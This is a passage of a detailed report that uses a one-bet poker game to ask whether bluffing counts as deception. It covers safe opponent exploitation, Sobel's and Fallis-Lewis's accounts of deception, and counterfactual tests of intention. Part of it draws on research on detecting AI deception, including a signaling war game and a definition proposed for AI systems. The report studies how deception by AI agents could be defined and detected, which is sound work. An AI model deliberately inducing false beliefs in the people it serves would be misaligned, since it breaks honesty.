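Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe the ideal as exploiting an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing, on average, at least what an equilibrium strategy would earn. Ganzfried and Sandholm explain that gambling only with money already won does not provide this guarantee. A player who is $50 ahead may just have been lucky against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and would then be taking risks with no expected gain to offset them. Ganzfried and Sandholm concluded in 2011 that safe exploitation was impossible, but according to Jeary and Turrini, researchers have since achieved it in small games.

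Many methods accept some possible loss but limit it. Johanson and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by McCracken and Bowling to choose, from all strategies that can lose no more than a fixed amount, the one that earns the most against the model. If Ben estimates a calling rate of 0.3 and is willing to risk 0.125 per hand, under this rule he should bluff with 75% of his losing hands.

The rule requires too much computation even in moderately large games, so Johanson and colleagues developed an alternative called the restricted Nash response. Ben imagines that Carl follows the model with probability *p*, and that otherwise Carl is free to play whatever hurts Ben most. He then chooses the strategy with the highest value of:

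*p* × (average against the model) + (1 − *p*) × (lowest average against anyone)

This gives an equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 and a best response to the model when *p* is 1. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2014) interprets *p* as the player's confidence in the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that for every restricted response, there is a limit on losses at which it is also the best choice under McCracken and Bowling's rule.

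The formula gives an odd, all-or-nothing result in the one-bet game. Suppose Ben's model has Carl calling 30% of bets. Starting from Ada's strategy, each additional tenth of his losers that Ben bets raises his average against the model by 0.02 and lowers his worst case by 0.05. The additional bluffs are worthwhile if 0.02*p* is greater than 0.05(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 5/7, or about 71%. Ben should bluff exactly as often as Ada if his confidence is below that level, and with every loser if it is above. The shares in between, including 75%, are as good as those two options only when *p* is exactly 5/7.

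Hold'em offers better terms. There, Johanson and colleagues found that a player could make a strategy far less exploitable by giving up only a little of the profit against the model. They tested this by preparing responses to seven programs and playing each response against all seven and a near-equilibrium program. The weakest of the seven was A60, a failed earlier attempt at an exploitative program. These are the results for the two responses to A60, in thousandths of a small bet per hand:

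| Strategy | Against A60 | Against the other seven programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | from −701 to −305 |
| Restricted response to A60 | +582 | from −45 to +63 |

The near-equilibrium program won 93 from A60, and the restricted response won about six times as much. The restricted response's worst result against any of the other programs was a loss of 45. Johanson and colleagues had chosen *p* so that this response would have an exploitability of about 100 in the simplified game they used to compute it.

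Later work has refined the method. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, set the probability *p* separately at each decision point, so that a program can rely more on the model where it has more observations. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, extend restricted responses to games too large to solve all at once. Ge, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, point out that in large games even programs that don't try to exploit anyone are somewhat exploitable, so they require only that adapting to an opponent not make a program more exploitable.

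### Three systems from 2026

Three groups published systems for exploiting opponents in 2026 and tested them mainly in Leduc hold'em, a game small enough to compute a perfect counter to any strategy. The systems differ in what they record about an opponent and in how they limit risk.

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Its inputs included 15 running frequencies of how often the opponent had folded, called and raised in five contexts, such as when facing a raise. In the first phase of training, the system played an equilibrium strategy while the network learned to predict the opponent's next action. In the second phase, it learned to move toward best responses, and further toward them against opponents who made bigger mistakes.

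In tests against 12 distorted versions of an equilibrium strategy, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play did. Most of this gain came from a "maniac" that raised far too often, against which StratFormer did 0.821 better. Against an opponent that called somewhat too often, it did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too much against players who rarely fold. They conclude that a program with an accurate opponent model must also learn the right response to it.

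*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) leaves more to the network. The network receives a record of every action and revealed card from earlier hands against the current opponent, and learns what to extract. Murgoci and colleagues trained it against current and past versions of itself and a set of weak players they had designed by hand. In Leduc hold'em, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand from those weak players, where equilibrium play won 0.41 and perfect counters would have won about 1.5. From 12 weak players it had not met in training, it won 1.16, compared with 0.53 for equilibrium play and about 1.9 for perfect counters.

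Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, put a strict limit on risk. They call their method confidence-scheduled restricted responses, and it works in four steps:

1. The program sorts the opponent's actions into 12 groups of similar situations and calculates a confidence interval for how often the opponent takes each action.
2. It treats a frequency as a mistake only if the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency. Even then, it assumes the smallest mistake that the interval allows.
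3. It computes restricted responses to this model at several values of *p*.
4. Before using a response, it calculates exactly how much that strategy could lose to a perfect counter, and rejects it if the answer is more than 0.15 chips per hand.

Li and Huang tested the method against 24 weak opponents in matches of 800 hands. Over the last fifth of each match, after it had time to adapt, the method earned an average of 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play, out of a possible 1.169. The most exploitable strategy it used could lose 0.150. They compared it with a program that had the same opponent model but played a full best response in a randomly chosen half of the hands and equilibrium in the rest. That program earned slightly more, 0.227, but its most exploitable strategy could lose 2.04.

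| System | What it records about the opponent | Gain over equilibrium play, per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| StratFormer | 15 frequencies of folds, calls and raises | 0.11 big blinds | Not reported |
| AlphaExploitem | All actions and revealed cards from earlier hands | 0.69 big blinds in training pool, 0.63 in new pool | Not reported |
| Confidence-scheduled restricted responses | Frequencies that clearly differ from equilibrium | 0.21 chips in the last fifth of each match | 0.15 chips |

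The gains don't show which system is best, because each group used different opponents. These records also don't show whether a system represents any of its opponent's beliefs.

For the first two systems, the researchers reported results against an equilibrium opponent instead of exploitability. StratFormer did 0.05 big blinds per hand worse than equilibrium play would have, and AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even. These results are weak evidence of safety. In the one-bet game, if Carl calls exactly half of all bets, every bettor who bets all winners averages 0.75, whatever share of losers they bluff with. A bettor who bluffs with every loser would therefore look as safe as Ada in this test, but would average 0.25 less per hand if Carl called every time.

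An exploiting player can also be deceived. Ganzfried and Sandholm describe an opponent who plays badly for a while to trick the exploiter, and then takes advantage of the response. Li and Huang tested their method against such an opponent. It showed a large weakness until the program adapted, and then it switched to a perfect counter. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand with the limit on risk and 1.25 without it.

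### Changing the opponent's habits

A judge often can't inspect a player's opponent model, but can check whether the player's bluffing rate changes when the opponent's habits do. In the one-bet game, Carl could call 30% of bets for a long stretch and then 80%. Ada would bet half of her losing hands throughout, while Ben would go from betting all of his to betting none.

The change in Carl's habits has to cross 50%, because the best response is the same at 40% as at 30%. To count the bluffs, the judge also needs to see the bettor's cards, including those from hands that Carl folded. The judge doesn't need many hands if the difference is this clear. A player who bluffs at random with half of all losing hands will bet ten out of ten losing hands only about once in a thousand tries.

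A judge testing a program can also hide the opponent's record from it. Murgoci and colleagues did this with AlphaExploitem, without changing anything else about the trained program. Its winnings fell from 1.10 to 0.54 big blinds per hand against the opponents from training, and from 1.16 to 0.52 against new ones, so about half of its winnings depended on having observed its opponent. A judge studying deception should count bluffs as well as winnings, because a program may be winning more by bluffing less.

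A bluffing rate that moves in the profitable direction is good evidence that the player has a model of the opponent. If the rate doesn't move, the player may still have one, because some players learn slowly. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about a thousand observations to confirm that an action's frequency has risen from 10% to 28%, while a match of 800 hands supplies between 40 and 155 observations for each group of situations. They tested their program against 12 opponents whose small mistakes were spread over many decisions. It had departed from equilibrium against only one of them after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a short match, a judge would usually have mistaken the program for a player like Ada.

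A player can also fail the test because he is cautious. If Ben has an accurate model of Carl but only 60% confidence in it, under the restricted response he bluffs exactly as often as Ada does.

The test also misses a model fitted to a whole population. Someone who has learned that most people fold too much may bluff with every losing hand against everybody. This is exploitative play, but it won't change when Carl does. AlphaExploitem's results may show this effect. With the record hidden, the program still won more than equilibrium play against the opponents it had trained against (0.54 compared with 0.41), but not against new opponents (0.52 compared with 0.53). Murgoci and colleagues suspect that the program without its record was fitted too closely to the training opponents. A judge can detect a population model by comparing the player's bluffing rate with the equilibrium rate, or by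 looking at the data the player learned from.

A judge who looks only at results against one opponent can make the opposite mistake, because a fixed strategy may happen to suit that opponent. A player who bets every hand out of habit averages 0.85 against a Carl who calls 30% of bets, the same as Ben does. Johanson and colleagues saw a milder case in hold'em. They prepared restricted responses to four known programs and let a player switch among them based on how well each was doing. Against two opponents for which they had prepared no response, this player won more than a near-equilibrium program did. So a profitable bluffing rate is not enough to show that a player has modeled the opponent. If Carl starts to call 80% of bets, the habitual bettor's average drops to 0.60, while a player with an up-to-date model of Carl would stop bluffing.

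## Was the target misled? False beliefs when the strategy is known

A judge who knows how a player chose a bet still doesn't know how it affected the target's beliefs. A bluff is hardest to describe as deception when the opponent knows the bluffer's whole strategy. Suppose Carl has read Ada's table before they play the one-bet game.

Carl starts each hand believing there is a 1/2 probability that Ada holds a loser. If she checks, he becomes certain of it. If she bets, he lowers the probability to 1/3, the share of her bets that are bluffs. So each time Ada bluffs, a careful opponent who knows her strategy becomes less confident of the truth. Economists who would agree on these numbers disagree about whether she has deceived him.

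### The argument that equilibrium excludes deception

Carl's 1/3 is the right probability, and he couldn't improve on it by thinking harder. Standard models of equilibrium require each player's beliefs to be correct in this way, following by Bayes' rule from the strategies the players really use.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, concluded that deception has no place in such models. They define deception as inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them to one's own advantage, and in equilibrium there are no false beliefs to exploit. They contrast this with poker, where they say a bluffer withholds private information to exploit a belief that is imprecise but not incorrect.

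Kartik and colleagues studied advice from people with a conflict of interest, such as financial analysts who recommend stocks too favorably. In the usual model, investors know about the analyst's bias and allow for it, so on average the advice doesn't mislead them. To explain why real recommendations do seem to mislead some investors, Kartik and colleagues added investors who take every recommendation literally. The analyst then inflates each report. Sophisticated investors work back from the report to the true value, while the credulous ones end up with false beliefs. If Carl thought that Ada bet only her winning hands, he would be in the same position as the credulous investors. After a bet, he would believe she had no chance of holding a losing hand, when the correct probability is 1/3.

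### Sobel's definition

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, reached the opposite conclusion. In his model, a sender knows the true state of the world and does something that a receiver observes. Sobel calls this a message, although it need not involve words. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. More exactly, message *m* is deceptive if there is an available message *n* for which:

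belief after *m* = *p* × (belief after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × (a belief that rules out the truth)

Here *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, and the belief after *n* must give the truth some probability. The belief after *m* is the better belief with some error mixed in.

When Ada holds a loser, *m* is the bet and *n* is the check:

(1/3 loser, 2/3 winner) = 1/3 × (certainly a loser) + 2/3 × (certainly a winner)

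The condition holds with *p* equal to 1/3, so the bluff deceives Carl. Ada's other actions don't deceive him: when she checks a loser, he learns the truth, and when she bets a winner, he gives the truth a probability of 2/3, whereas a check would have convinced him that she held a loser.

Sobel calls a belief rational if it follows correctly from the sender's strategy, and accurate if it assigns probability 1 to the truth. After a bluff, Carl's belief is rational but inaccurate. Sobel didn't want to attribute every inaccurate belief to deception, because a receiver can be ignorant through no fault of the sender. Comparing the sender's message with others she could have sent limits her responsibility to errors she could have prevented. If Carl would believe the same thing whatever Ada did, she can't deceive him.

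In one of the cases that made Ben hard to judge, Carl pays no attention to what a bet might mean and folds because he hates to risk money. He may lose a great deal to Ben's bluffs, but Ben hasn't deceived him on Sobel's definition, because the bets haven't changed his beliefs.

Sobel also found that mixed equilibrium strategies, which choose at random between actions, are typically deceptive in zero-sum games where one player (the sender) has private information and the other (the receiver) observes the sender's action. The exceptions are games where the receiver would act the same if he knew the truth, or where his choice doesn't affect the sender. In the one-bet game, Ada sometimes bets a losing hand and sometimes checks it. The two actions leave Carl with different beliefs about the same hand, so one of those beliefs must be further from the truth.

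### Lying, damage and bluffing

Sobel separates deception from three other things that people often run together with it.

| Term | Sobel's test | Ada's bet with a loser |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The message has an accepted meaning that the sender believes to be false | No |
| Deception | Another message would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth | Yes |
| Damage | Another message would have led to a better result for the receiver | Not on average, at equilibrium |
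| Bluff | The message is deceptive, and the sender would do better with a different one if the receiver knew the truth | Yes |

Ada's bet is not a lie, because a bet has no accepted meaning in the way that a sentence does. Lies need not deceive. If all letters of recommendation exaggerate by the same amount, an experienced reader subtracts the exaggeration and learns the truth. Carl can't make a similar correction, because Ada makes the same bet with both kinds of hand. Knowing the sender's strategy protects the receiver completely only if the sender does something different in each state of the world. *Deception Aversion* (Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo, 2025) reports an experiment in which many people even lied to avoid deceiving somebody.

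Sobel's sense of "bluff" is wider than the poker term, because it also covers disguising a strong hand as a weak one. Ada's bet with a losing hand meets his test, because if Carl could see her hand, he would call and she would do better to check.

The result for damage is more surprising. When Ada checks a loser, Carl wins the pot of 1. When she bets it, he gets 0 if he folds and 2 if he calls. At the equilibrium calling rate of one half, that also averages 1. Every one of her bluffs deceives him, and on average they cost him nothing. If he calls only 30% of bets, he averages 0.6 against a bluff, so each one costs him 0.4. If he calls 80%, he averages 1.6 and profits from being bluffed. (Sobel's test assumes that a message does not itself change what the receiver can win, which isn't quite true of a bet.)

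Sobel proves that deception causes damage under certain conditions. One is that no decision that is best for the receiver under the worse belief would also be best under the better one. Carl's situation does not meet this condition. At a probability of 1/3, calling and folding are equally good for him, and calling would also be best if he knew the truth.

Some official standards define deception partly by the damage it does. The US Federal Trade Commission considers a practice deceptive only if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and has a material impact on the consumer. A judge applying a standard like that has to ask how the bluff affected Carl's decision as well as his beliefs.

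### The sender's model of her audience

Whether a statement is a lie depends only on what the words mean and what the speaker believes. Sobel argues that deception, by contrast, requires a theory of mind, because the deceiver needs some idea of how her audience will interpret her actions. He defines deception from her point of view, using the beliefs she expects each message to produce.

This is a problem for the proposed distinction between Ada and Ben, which was appealing partly because Ben has a model of the person he is playing and Ada doesn't. The sender in Sobel's equilibrium also has a correct model of her audience. She knows that a bet will leave the receiver's belief at 1/3 and a check will leave him certain. On Sobel's account, a player can deceive without departing from equilibrium to exploit a particular opponent.

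However, Sobel assumes that the sender has this model. A real Ada may follow her table without working out the 1/3. The self-play procedure that can produce such a table uses the other copy's calling rate but doesn't represent what that copy believes. Sobel's formula can still test the bet's effect in such cases, because it needs only Carl's belief after a bet, the belief he would have had after a check, and Ada's actual hand. Passing the test doesn't establish that Ada represented Carl's beliefs. Sobel himself expects that intending to deceive will not always coincide with succeeding when sender and receiver start from different beliefs about the world.

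### Is a correct probability a false belief?

Carl thinks there is a one-in-three chance that Ada is bluffing, and given what he can know, he is right. On the traditional definition, which requires a false belief, her bluff deceives him only if he also concludes that she has the winning hand. Some players would conclude that from a two-thirds probability. Carl's fold doesn't show whether he did, because folding and calling earn him the same on average.

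But "imprecise" is not a good description of what happened to Carl either. Before Ada acted, his belief was imprecise because her cards were hidden, and he gave the truth a probability of 1/2. Her bluff lowered that to 1/3, which made his belief more definite but tilted it toward the wrong hand. Ada caused that drop, though she is not responsible for his initial uncertainty.

Fallis and Lewis discuss a signal with the same numbers, which lowers the probability of the true state from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises that of the only false state from 1/2 to 2/3. They think this shift is clearly enough to mislead the receiver on any measure of inaccuracy, even though the receiver responds as well as possible to the sender's strategy.

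Fallis and Lewis compare the receiver's belief after the signal with his belief before it, while Sobel compares it with the belief that another signal would have produced. Sobel considered using the earlier belief but rejected it, partly because it can make a message count as deceptive even when the message has no influence on the receiver. Both baselines give the same result for Ada's bluff. They give different results if Ben bets every hand and Carl knows it. A bet then gives Carl no information, so his belief stays at 1/2. If Carl would have taken a check as proof of a losing hand, Ben's bluff is deceptive on Sobel's definition. Fallis and Lewis would say that Ben has only withheld information from Carl.

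A drawback of Sobel's baseline is that the verdict depends on what the sender could have done instead. At some tables a player could turn her cards face up. If that counts as an available message, Ada deceives Carl even when she bets a winner, because he gives her winning hand a probability of 2/3 instead of being certain of it. Sobel accepts this result for sellers who reveal part of the truth when they could credibly reveal all of it. In poker, it would make everyone who hides their cards a deceiver, so a judge should compare a bet only with the other moves in the game, such as checking.

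### Right on average, wrong in this hand

A defender of the equilibrium view can reply that Ada's strategy as a whole informs Carl. The probability he gives to her real hand is 2/3 when she bets a winner, 1/3 when she bluffs and 1 when she checks. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is 2/3. If he ignored her actions, the probability would always be 1/2.

These averages describe the strategy, but people accuse each other of deception over particular acts. In *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, a set of slides on his later work, Sobel (2023) describes his approach as "interim, not ex ante". He considers the receiver's belief after chance has settled the state of the world, not the receiver's prospects beforehand. He adds that a receiver may prefer, in advance, an equilibrium in which the receiver will sometimes be deceived. A shopkeeper who knows that one banknote in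 a thousand is forged has the right probability in mind when he accepts a forged one, and he may be better off accepting banknotes than refusing them all, but the forger has still deceived him.

A comment on the forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a numerical example. Suppose that 49% of a population are good and never lie, another 49% are evil but tell the truth, and the remaining 2% are evil and lie. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. The chance that he is evil falls from 51% to about 4%. If he is a liar, his lie has worked even though you knew exactly how many liars there were.

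Definitions based on tendencies don't settle whether the target was misled. Thormann (2026) quotes one that Tarsney proposed in 2025 for AI systems, by which a statement is deceptive if it "tends to" move the listener's beliefs away from those she would hold under better conditions. To apply it to poker, a judge has to decide which tendency to measure. Ada's bets as a group tend to move Carl toward the truth, since she has the winning hand in two thirds of them, but her bets with losing hands always move him away from it.

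In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez raises a more serious objection to theories that identify deception by a signal's effects. He shows that these theories can label a signal deceptive even when sender and receiver are cooperating fully and neither is exploiting the other. But his cases depend on a partial common interest, and Ada and Carl have none.

### When knowing about the bluffs does neutralize them

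A known deception can stop misleading its target. The forum post describes a firefly exploring an area that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so when a predator begins to copy the signal, its flash convinces the firefly that a mate is there. Suppose predators come to flash as reliably as mates do, and the fireflies adapt. A flash now rules out only the empty area, and the probability of a predator rises from 1/6 to 1/3. Fallis and Lewis accept that the predator's flash was misleading when the mimicry began and no longer is. They evidently found this uncomfortable, since their *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers a new account of what signals mean, on which the mimic does mislead its prey.

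Ada's bluffs don't become harmless in this way, because she bluffs less often than she could. A bet is twice as likely to come from a winner as from a loser, so it makes Carl more confident that she has a winner even when she doesn't. If she bet every loser too, he would learn nothing from a bet. In equilibrium, she bluffs rarely enough that her bets remain partly believable, so each bluff can mislead him.

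With more than two possible hands, whether the target was misled can depend on how one measures closeness to the truth. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern model, hands are numbers between 0 and 1. When the pot and the bet are both 1, the player should bet every hand below 1/9 or above 7/9 and check the rest. If the player bets a hand of 0.05, a caller who knows the strategy still considers 0.05 possible, while a check would have ruled it out. By Sobel's original definition, this bluff isn't deceptive. That agrees with his statement that bluffs, as he defines them, do not arise in two-player zero-sum games when the equilibrium involves no random choice.

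A caller, though, only needs to know whether his hand is better, not exactly what the bettor holds. Sobel later proposed a family of definitions for different kinds of decisions, and the one for yes-or-no decisions depends only on the probability that "yes" is the right answer. A caller who holds 5/9 gives himself a 1/3 chance of having the better hand after the bet, and would have given himself 2/3 after a check, so by this definition the bluff deceives him. It doesn't deceive a caller who holds 2/9, who gives himself 1/3 after the bet and would have given himself 1/6 after a check. This definition seems the better guide for real poker, where the decision is usually whether to call.

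### Opponents who don't know the strategy

The claim that equilibrium excludes false beliefs applies only when both players are in equilibrium, so a player who uses an equilibrium strategy may still give an opponent a false belief. Ada's guarantee of 0.75 holds even against opponents who have never seen her table and guess its contents badly. Libratus's opponents were in that position. They could not have known how often it bluffed with a bet of many times the pot, since even its designers were surprised that it made such bets at all.

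Partial knowledge of a strategy may not prevent false beliefs. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) models players whose knowledge of an opponent's strategy is correct but coarse. In one of its examples, which Sobel analyzes, a game has two rounds, and half of the first players always choose U. The other half choose U in the first round and D in the second, so they play U half of the time overall. Suppose an opponent knows how often each type plays U overall, but not in which round. When he sees U in the first round, he calculates a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3, that he faces the type that always chooses U. The right answer is 1/2, because both types open with U. The player who switches to D then profits from his mistake. Carl could make the same kind of error in hold'em if he knew how often Ada bluffed overall, but not that she saved her bluffs for large bets.

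We can apply the two standards to four versions of the same event, in which a player bets a losing hand in the one-bet game. In all four, Carl would take a check as proof that the player's hand was losing.

| Bettor | What Carl thinks the strategy is | Carl's probability of a loser | Correct probability | False belief, as Kartik and colleagues use the term? | Deceptive, by Sobel's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
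| Ada | Her actual table | 1/3 | 1/3 | No | Yes |
| Ada | She never bluffs | 0 | 1/3 | Yes | Yes |
| Ben, betting every hand | The same as Ada's | 1/3 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Ben, betting every hand | He bets every hand | 1/2 | 1/2 | No | Yes |

Neither standard separates equilibrium play from exploitative play. Whether Carl has a false belief in the stricter sense depends on what he knows about the bettor, and Ada's bluff can leave him further from the truth than Ben's. A judge therefore can't infer from the bettor's method how likely Carl thought a bluff was, and has to ask him or find out in some other way.

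### Consent and known rules

Poker players know that the rules allow bluffing, but this does not necessarily mean that they have agreed to it or that a bluff deceives nobody.

McBain (2003), in *The Moral Poker Face*, accepts the first half of this but not the second. He describes bluffing as essentially a type of deception, which is permissible in poker and sometimes required. He disputes László Mérő's argument that bluffing is also permissible in everyday life, partly because people in everyday situations don't share the knowledge that bluffing is part of the game. On this view, the shared knowledge helps make the deception acceptable, but it is still deception. That seems right. Someone who joins a drug trial and agrees that she may receive a placebo accepts that the researchers may leave her with a false belief, and she would have nothing to accept if they couldn't.

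It isn't clear that poker players consent to being bluffed. Carl would presumably prefer that Ada didn't bluff him. *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation* argues that people generally don't consent to lies about the worst price a negotiator would accept, but that in some negotiations they knowingly take the risk of being told them, which can make such lies acceptable, as lies are in poker. This describes Carl better than consent does, and the risk he takes is a risk of being deceived.

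Players also accept deception only within limits. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Honour Among Thieves* describes a poker player, The-G, who lied to an opponent during a hand. Three players and two floor staff had to drag the opponent to the ground to stop a fight. The-G had broken no formal rule, and the article accepts that deception is integral to poker, but it considers the lie morally unacceptable. A judge deciding whether a bluff was wrong needs to know customs like these.

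Known rules affect whether the target is deceived only through what they lead him to believe. If Carl doesn't know that players may bet weak hands, he will take Ada's bet as proof of a winning hand. If he knows the rule but guesses that one bet in ten is a bluff, he will put the chance of a losing hand at 10%. If he has read her table, he will put it at 33%. Signing an agreement to accept bluffs would change these estimates only if reading it taught him something about how Ada plays.

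## Was the effect aimed at? Testing for intention

Ada's and Ben's bluffs can each leave Carl with a less accurate belief than a check would have. That effect may be why they bet, or it may be a side effect of a bet they made for some other reason. Nobody can observe a reason directly, so several researchers ask instead what the player would have done in other circumstances. They ask whether the player would still have a reason to prefer this act if the effect were certain to happen anyway.

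*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. She wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway, so she waters them intending to make them grow. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would still have set the fire if the car had been sure to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. He would have left the garage alone if the insurer had been going to pay him anyway, so he did intend to get the payment.

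### The definition and its legal variant

The formal version of this test comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Their agent has probabilities for how the world works and a utility for each outcome, meaning a number for how much it values that outcome. It intends an act if it had an alternative and expected no alternative to do better. Intending an outcome takes more. When only one outcome is at issue, the agent intends to affect it if two conditions hold:

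1. If the outcome stayed as the act would have made it, some alternative would be at least as good as the act.
2. With nothing held fixed, the act is strictly better than the alternatives.

The second condition follows from a more general rule that the set of intended outcomes must be as small as possible. This rule covers people who act for several reasons. For example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it if one of them were certain to die anyway, but not if both were, so he intends both deaths. If he wanted only Rufus dead, the set would not include Sibella's death.

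Ward and colleagues refined the definition so that an agent intends only outcomes it believes it can cause. They also gave a behavioral version for systems whose beliefs nobody can inspect, in which an observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the system behaves differently.

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) started from criminal law instead. On this account, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that the act could cause it, and aimed at it. The result need not be likely, so an assassin who fires from very far away and happens to hit still intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" when success is uncertain, as with a lottery ticket. The legal rule seems better for judging bluffs, since otherwise a bluff would be more innocent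 the less likely it was to work.

In law, someone who intends an end also intends the steps necessary to reach it. In some cases the law also treats a nearly certain side effect as intended, which lawyers call oblique intent. The standard example is a man who bombs a plane for the insurance money and has no wish to kill the passengers. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, shows that the counterfactual test does not count their deaths as intended, and adds a clause that does. The clause covers side effects that are nearly certain either given the act or if the plan succeeds. A man whose bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding therefore still obliquely intends the deaths, because his plan cannot succeed without an explosion.

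### An equilibrium strategy that passes the test

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, applied the test to a small war game. A signaler is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and either defends or retreats. The target sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaler or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise nothing. The signaler earns 2 if the target doesn't attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

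At equilibrium the signaler always defends, and the target attacks only after a retreat. It is easy to check that neither can gain by changing. A strong signaler gets 3 from defending and 0 from retreating. The target learns nothing from a defense, because both types defend, so it still gives strength a probability of 0.9. Holding back then earns it 0.9 on average and attacking 0.1. (A retreat never happens at equilibrium, and attacking after one is the target's best choice as long as it would take a retreat as a sign of weakness.) That leaves the weak signaler:

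| Weak signaler's action | Payoff at equilibrium | Payoff if the target will not attack in any case |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

A weak signaler defends because that gets it 2 rather than 1. If it were sure it wouldn't be attacked, it would retreat and get 3. So it defends with the intention of preventing an attack.

Sahbane and colleagues say that a signaler deceives a target about a proposition if the signaler intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the signaler does not believe it. They infer belief from behavior too. The target believes that the signaler is strong if the target acts as it would after seeing a strong signaler, and would have acted differently after seeing a weak one. The target leaves the weak signaler alone, and would have attacked if it had known the signaler was weak. By this definition,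 the weak signaler's defense is intentional deception.

The signaler has no model of a particular opponent and is not exploiting anyone's mistakes. If the definition is right, equilibrium play can be intentional deception, and the proposed line between Ada and Ben is in the wrong place.

But the definition is easier to satisfy than the traditional one. The target's "false belief" is a correct probability of 0.9, which the defense did not change. It counts as a belief because beliefs are inferred from actions and the target must either attack or not. By the same rule, Carl would have a false belief even if he judged the odds of a bluff correctly and folded only because he hates losing a big pot.

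Sahbane and colleagues' definition also differs from the traditional one in the intention it requires. Their signaler must aim at the target's decision, while the traditional deceiver must aim at a belief. The formal definition of lying that Heidenreich rates most highly requires an intention that the other agent believe the proposition. In the war game, we can easily account for this by adding the target's belief to the model as a step between the defense and the decision. That belief also passes the test for intention, because a weak signaler would retreat and get 3 if the target were going to think it strong anyway.

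Including such a step in a model can change whether the agent counts as intending an effect. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. The agent intends only the collision if the model represents the collision and the man's death as separate events, but intends the death if the model represents them as one event.

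### Why one equilibrium bluff gives no clear verdict

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't discuss poker, so applying their definition to the one-bet game is this report's own analysis. To test a bluff, we suppose that Carl would give up the pot with the same hands even if the bettor checked, and ask whether the bettor would still have a reason to bet a losing hand.

| Bettor with a losing hand | Bluff | Check | Check, if Carl would give up the pot anyway | Intends the fold? |
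|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, when Carl calls 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Ben, when Carl calls 30% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Ada, if 90% of hands were winners | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Ben meets both conditions. He prefers the bluff as things stand, but would not prefer it if he were going to win the pot anyway. Ada fails the second condition because her bluff earns no more than a check. Under the definition, she intends to bet, since nothing else would do better, but she does not intend any outcome by betting.

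The last row shows that this result does not support the distinction between Ada and Ben. With that many winners, Ada bets every hand at equilibrium and Carl always folds, so her bluff earns 1 instead of 0 and she intends the fold. The same thing happens in the von Neumann–Morgenstern model with a pot and a bet of 1. A hand of 0.05 averages about 0.11 from a bluff and 0.05 from a check, so an equilibrium player has a clear reason to bluff with it. The test fails to find an intention only where the strategy randomizes between two actions, because an equilibrium player does that only when both earn the same.

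Indifference between two actions is a poor reason to conclude that an agent had no intent. A thief who is exactly indifferent between picking a pocket and walking on still means to take the wallet if he picks the pocket. Ward and colleagues avoid the problem in one of their proofs by assuming that an agent departs from its default policy only for a strictly higher payoff. Ada's bluff breaks that assumption, so "no intended outcome" here means only that the test can't settle whether she meant to deceive.

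The test has another difficulty in Ben's case. Suppose Carl were going to think Ben had a winner whatever Ben did. Ben would still have to bet, because if he checked, the players would compare hands and he would lose. So Carl's fold passes the test but his belief does not, even if he folds only because of that belief. The war game didn't have this problem because a weak signaler can benefit from the target's belief without defending. In poker, a bet gives Carl both evidence and the chance to fold, and the test cannot separate the two.

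If Carl will fold only when he thinks Ben has a strong hand, that belief is a necessary step toward the fold. Under Ashton's rule about means, Ben then intends both the belief and the fold, provided he sees the connection. If Carl folds because he hates risk, his belief is not a step toward the fold and is at most a side effect.

### The reason for the whole strategy

Ward and colleagues define intention for policies, their term for strategies, as well as for single acts. This suits Ada, who chose a table rather than a single bet. Her obvious alternative is a strategy that never bluffs.

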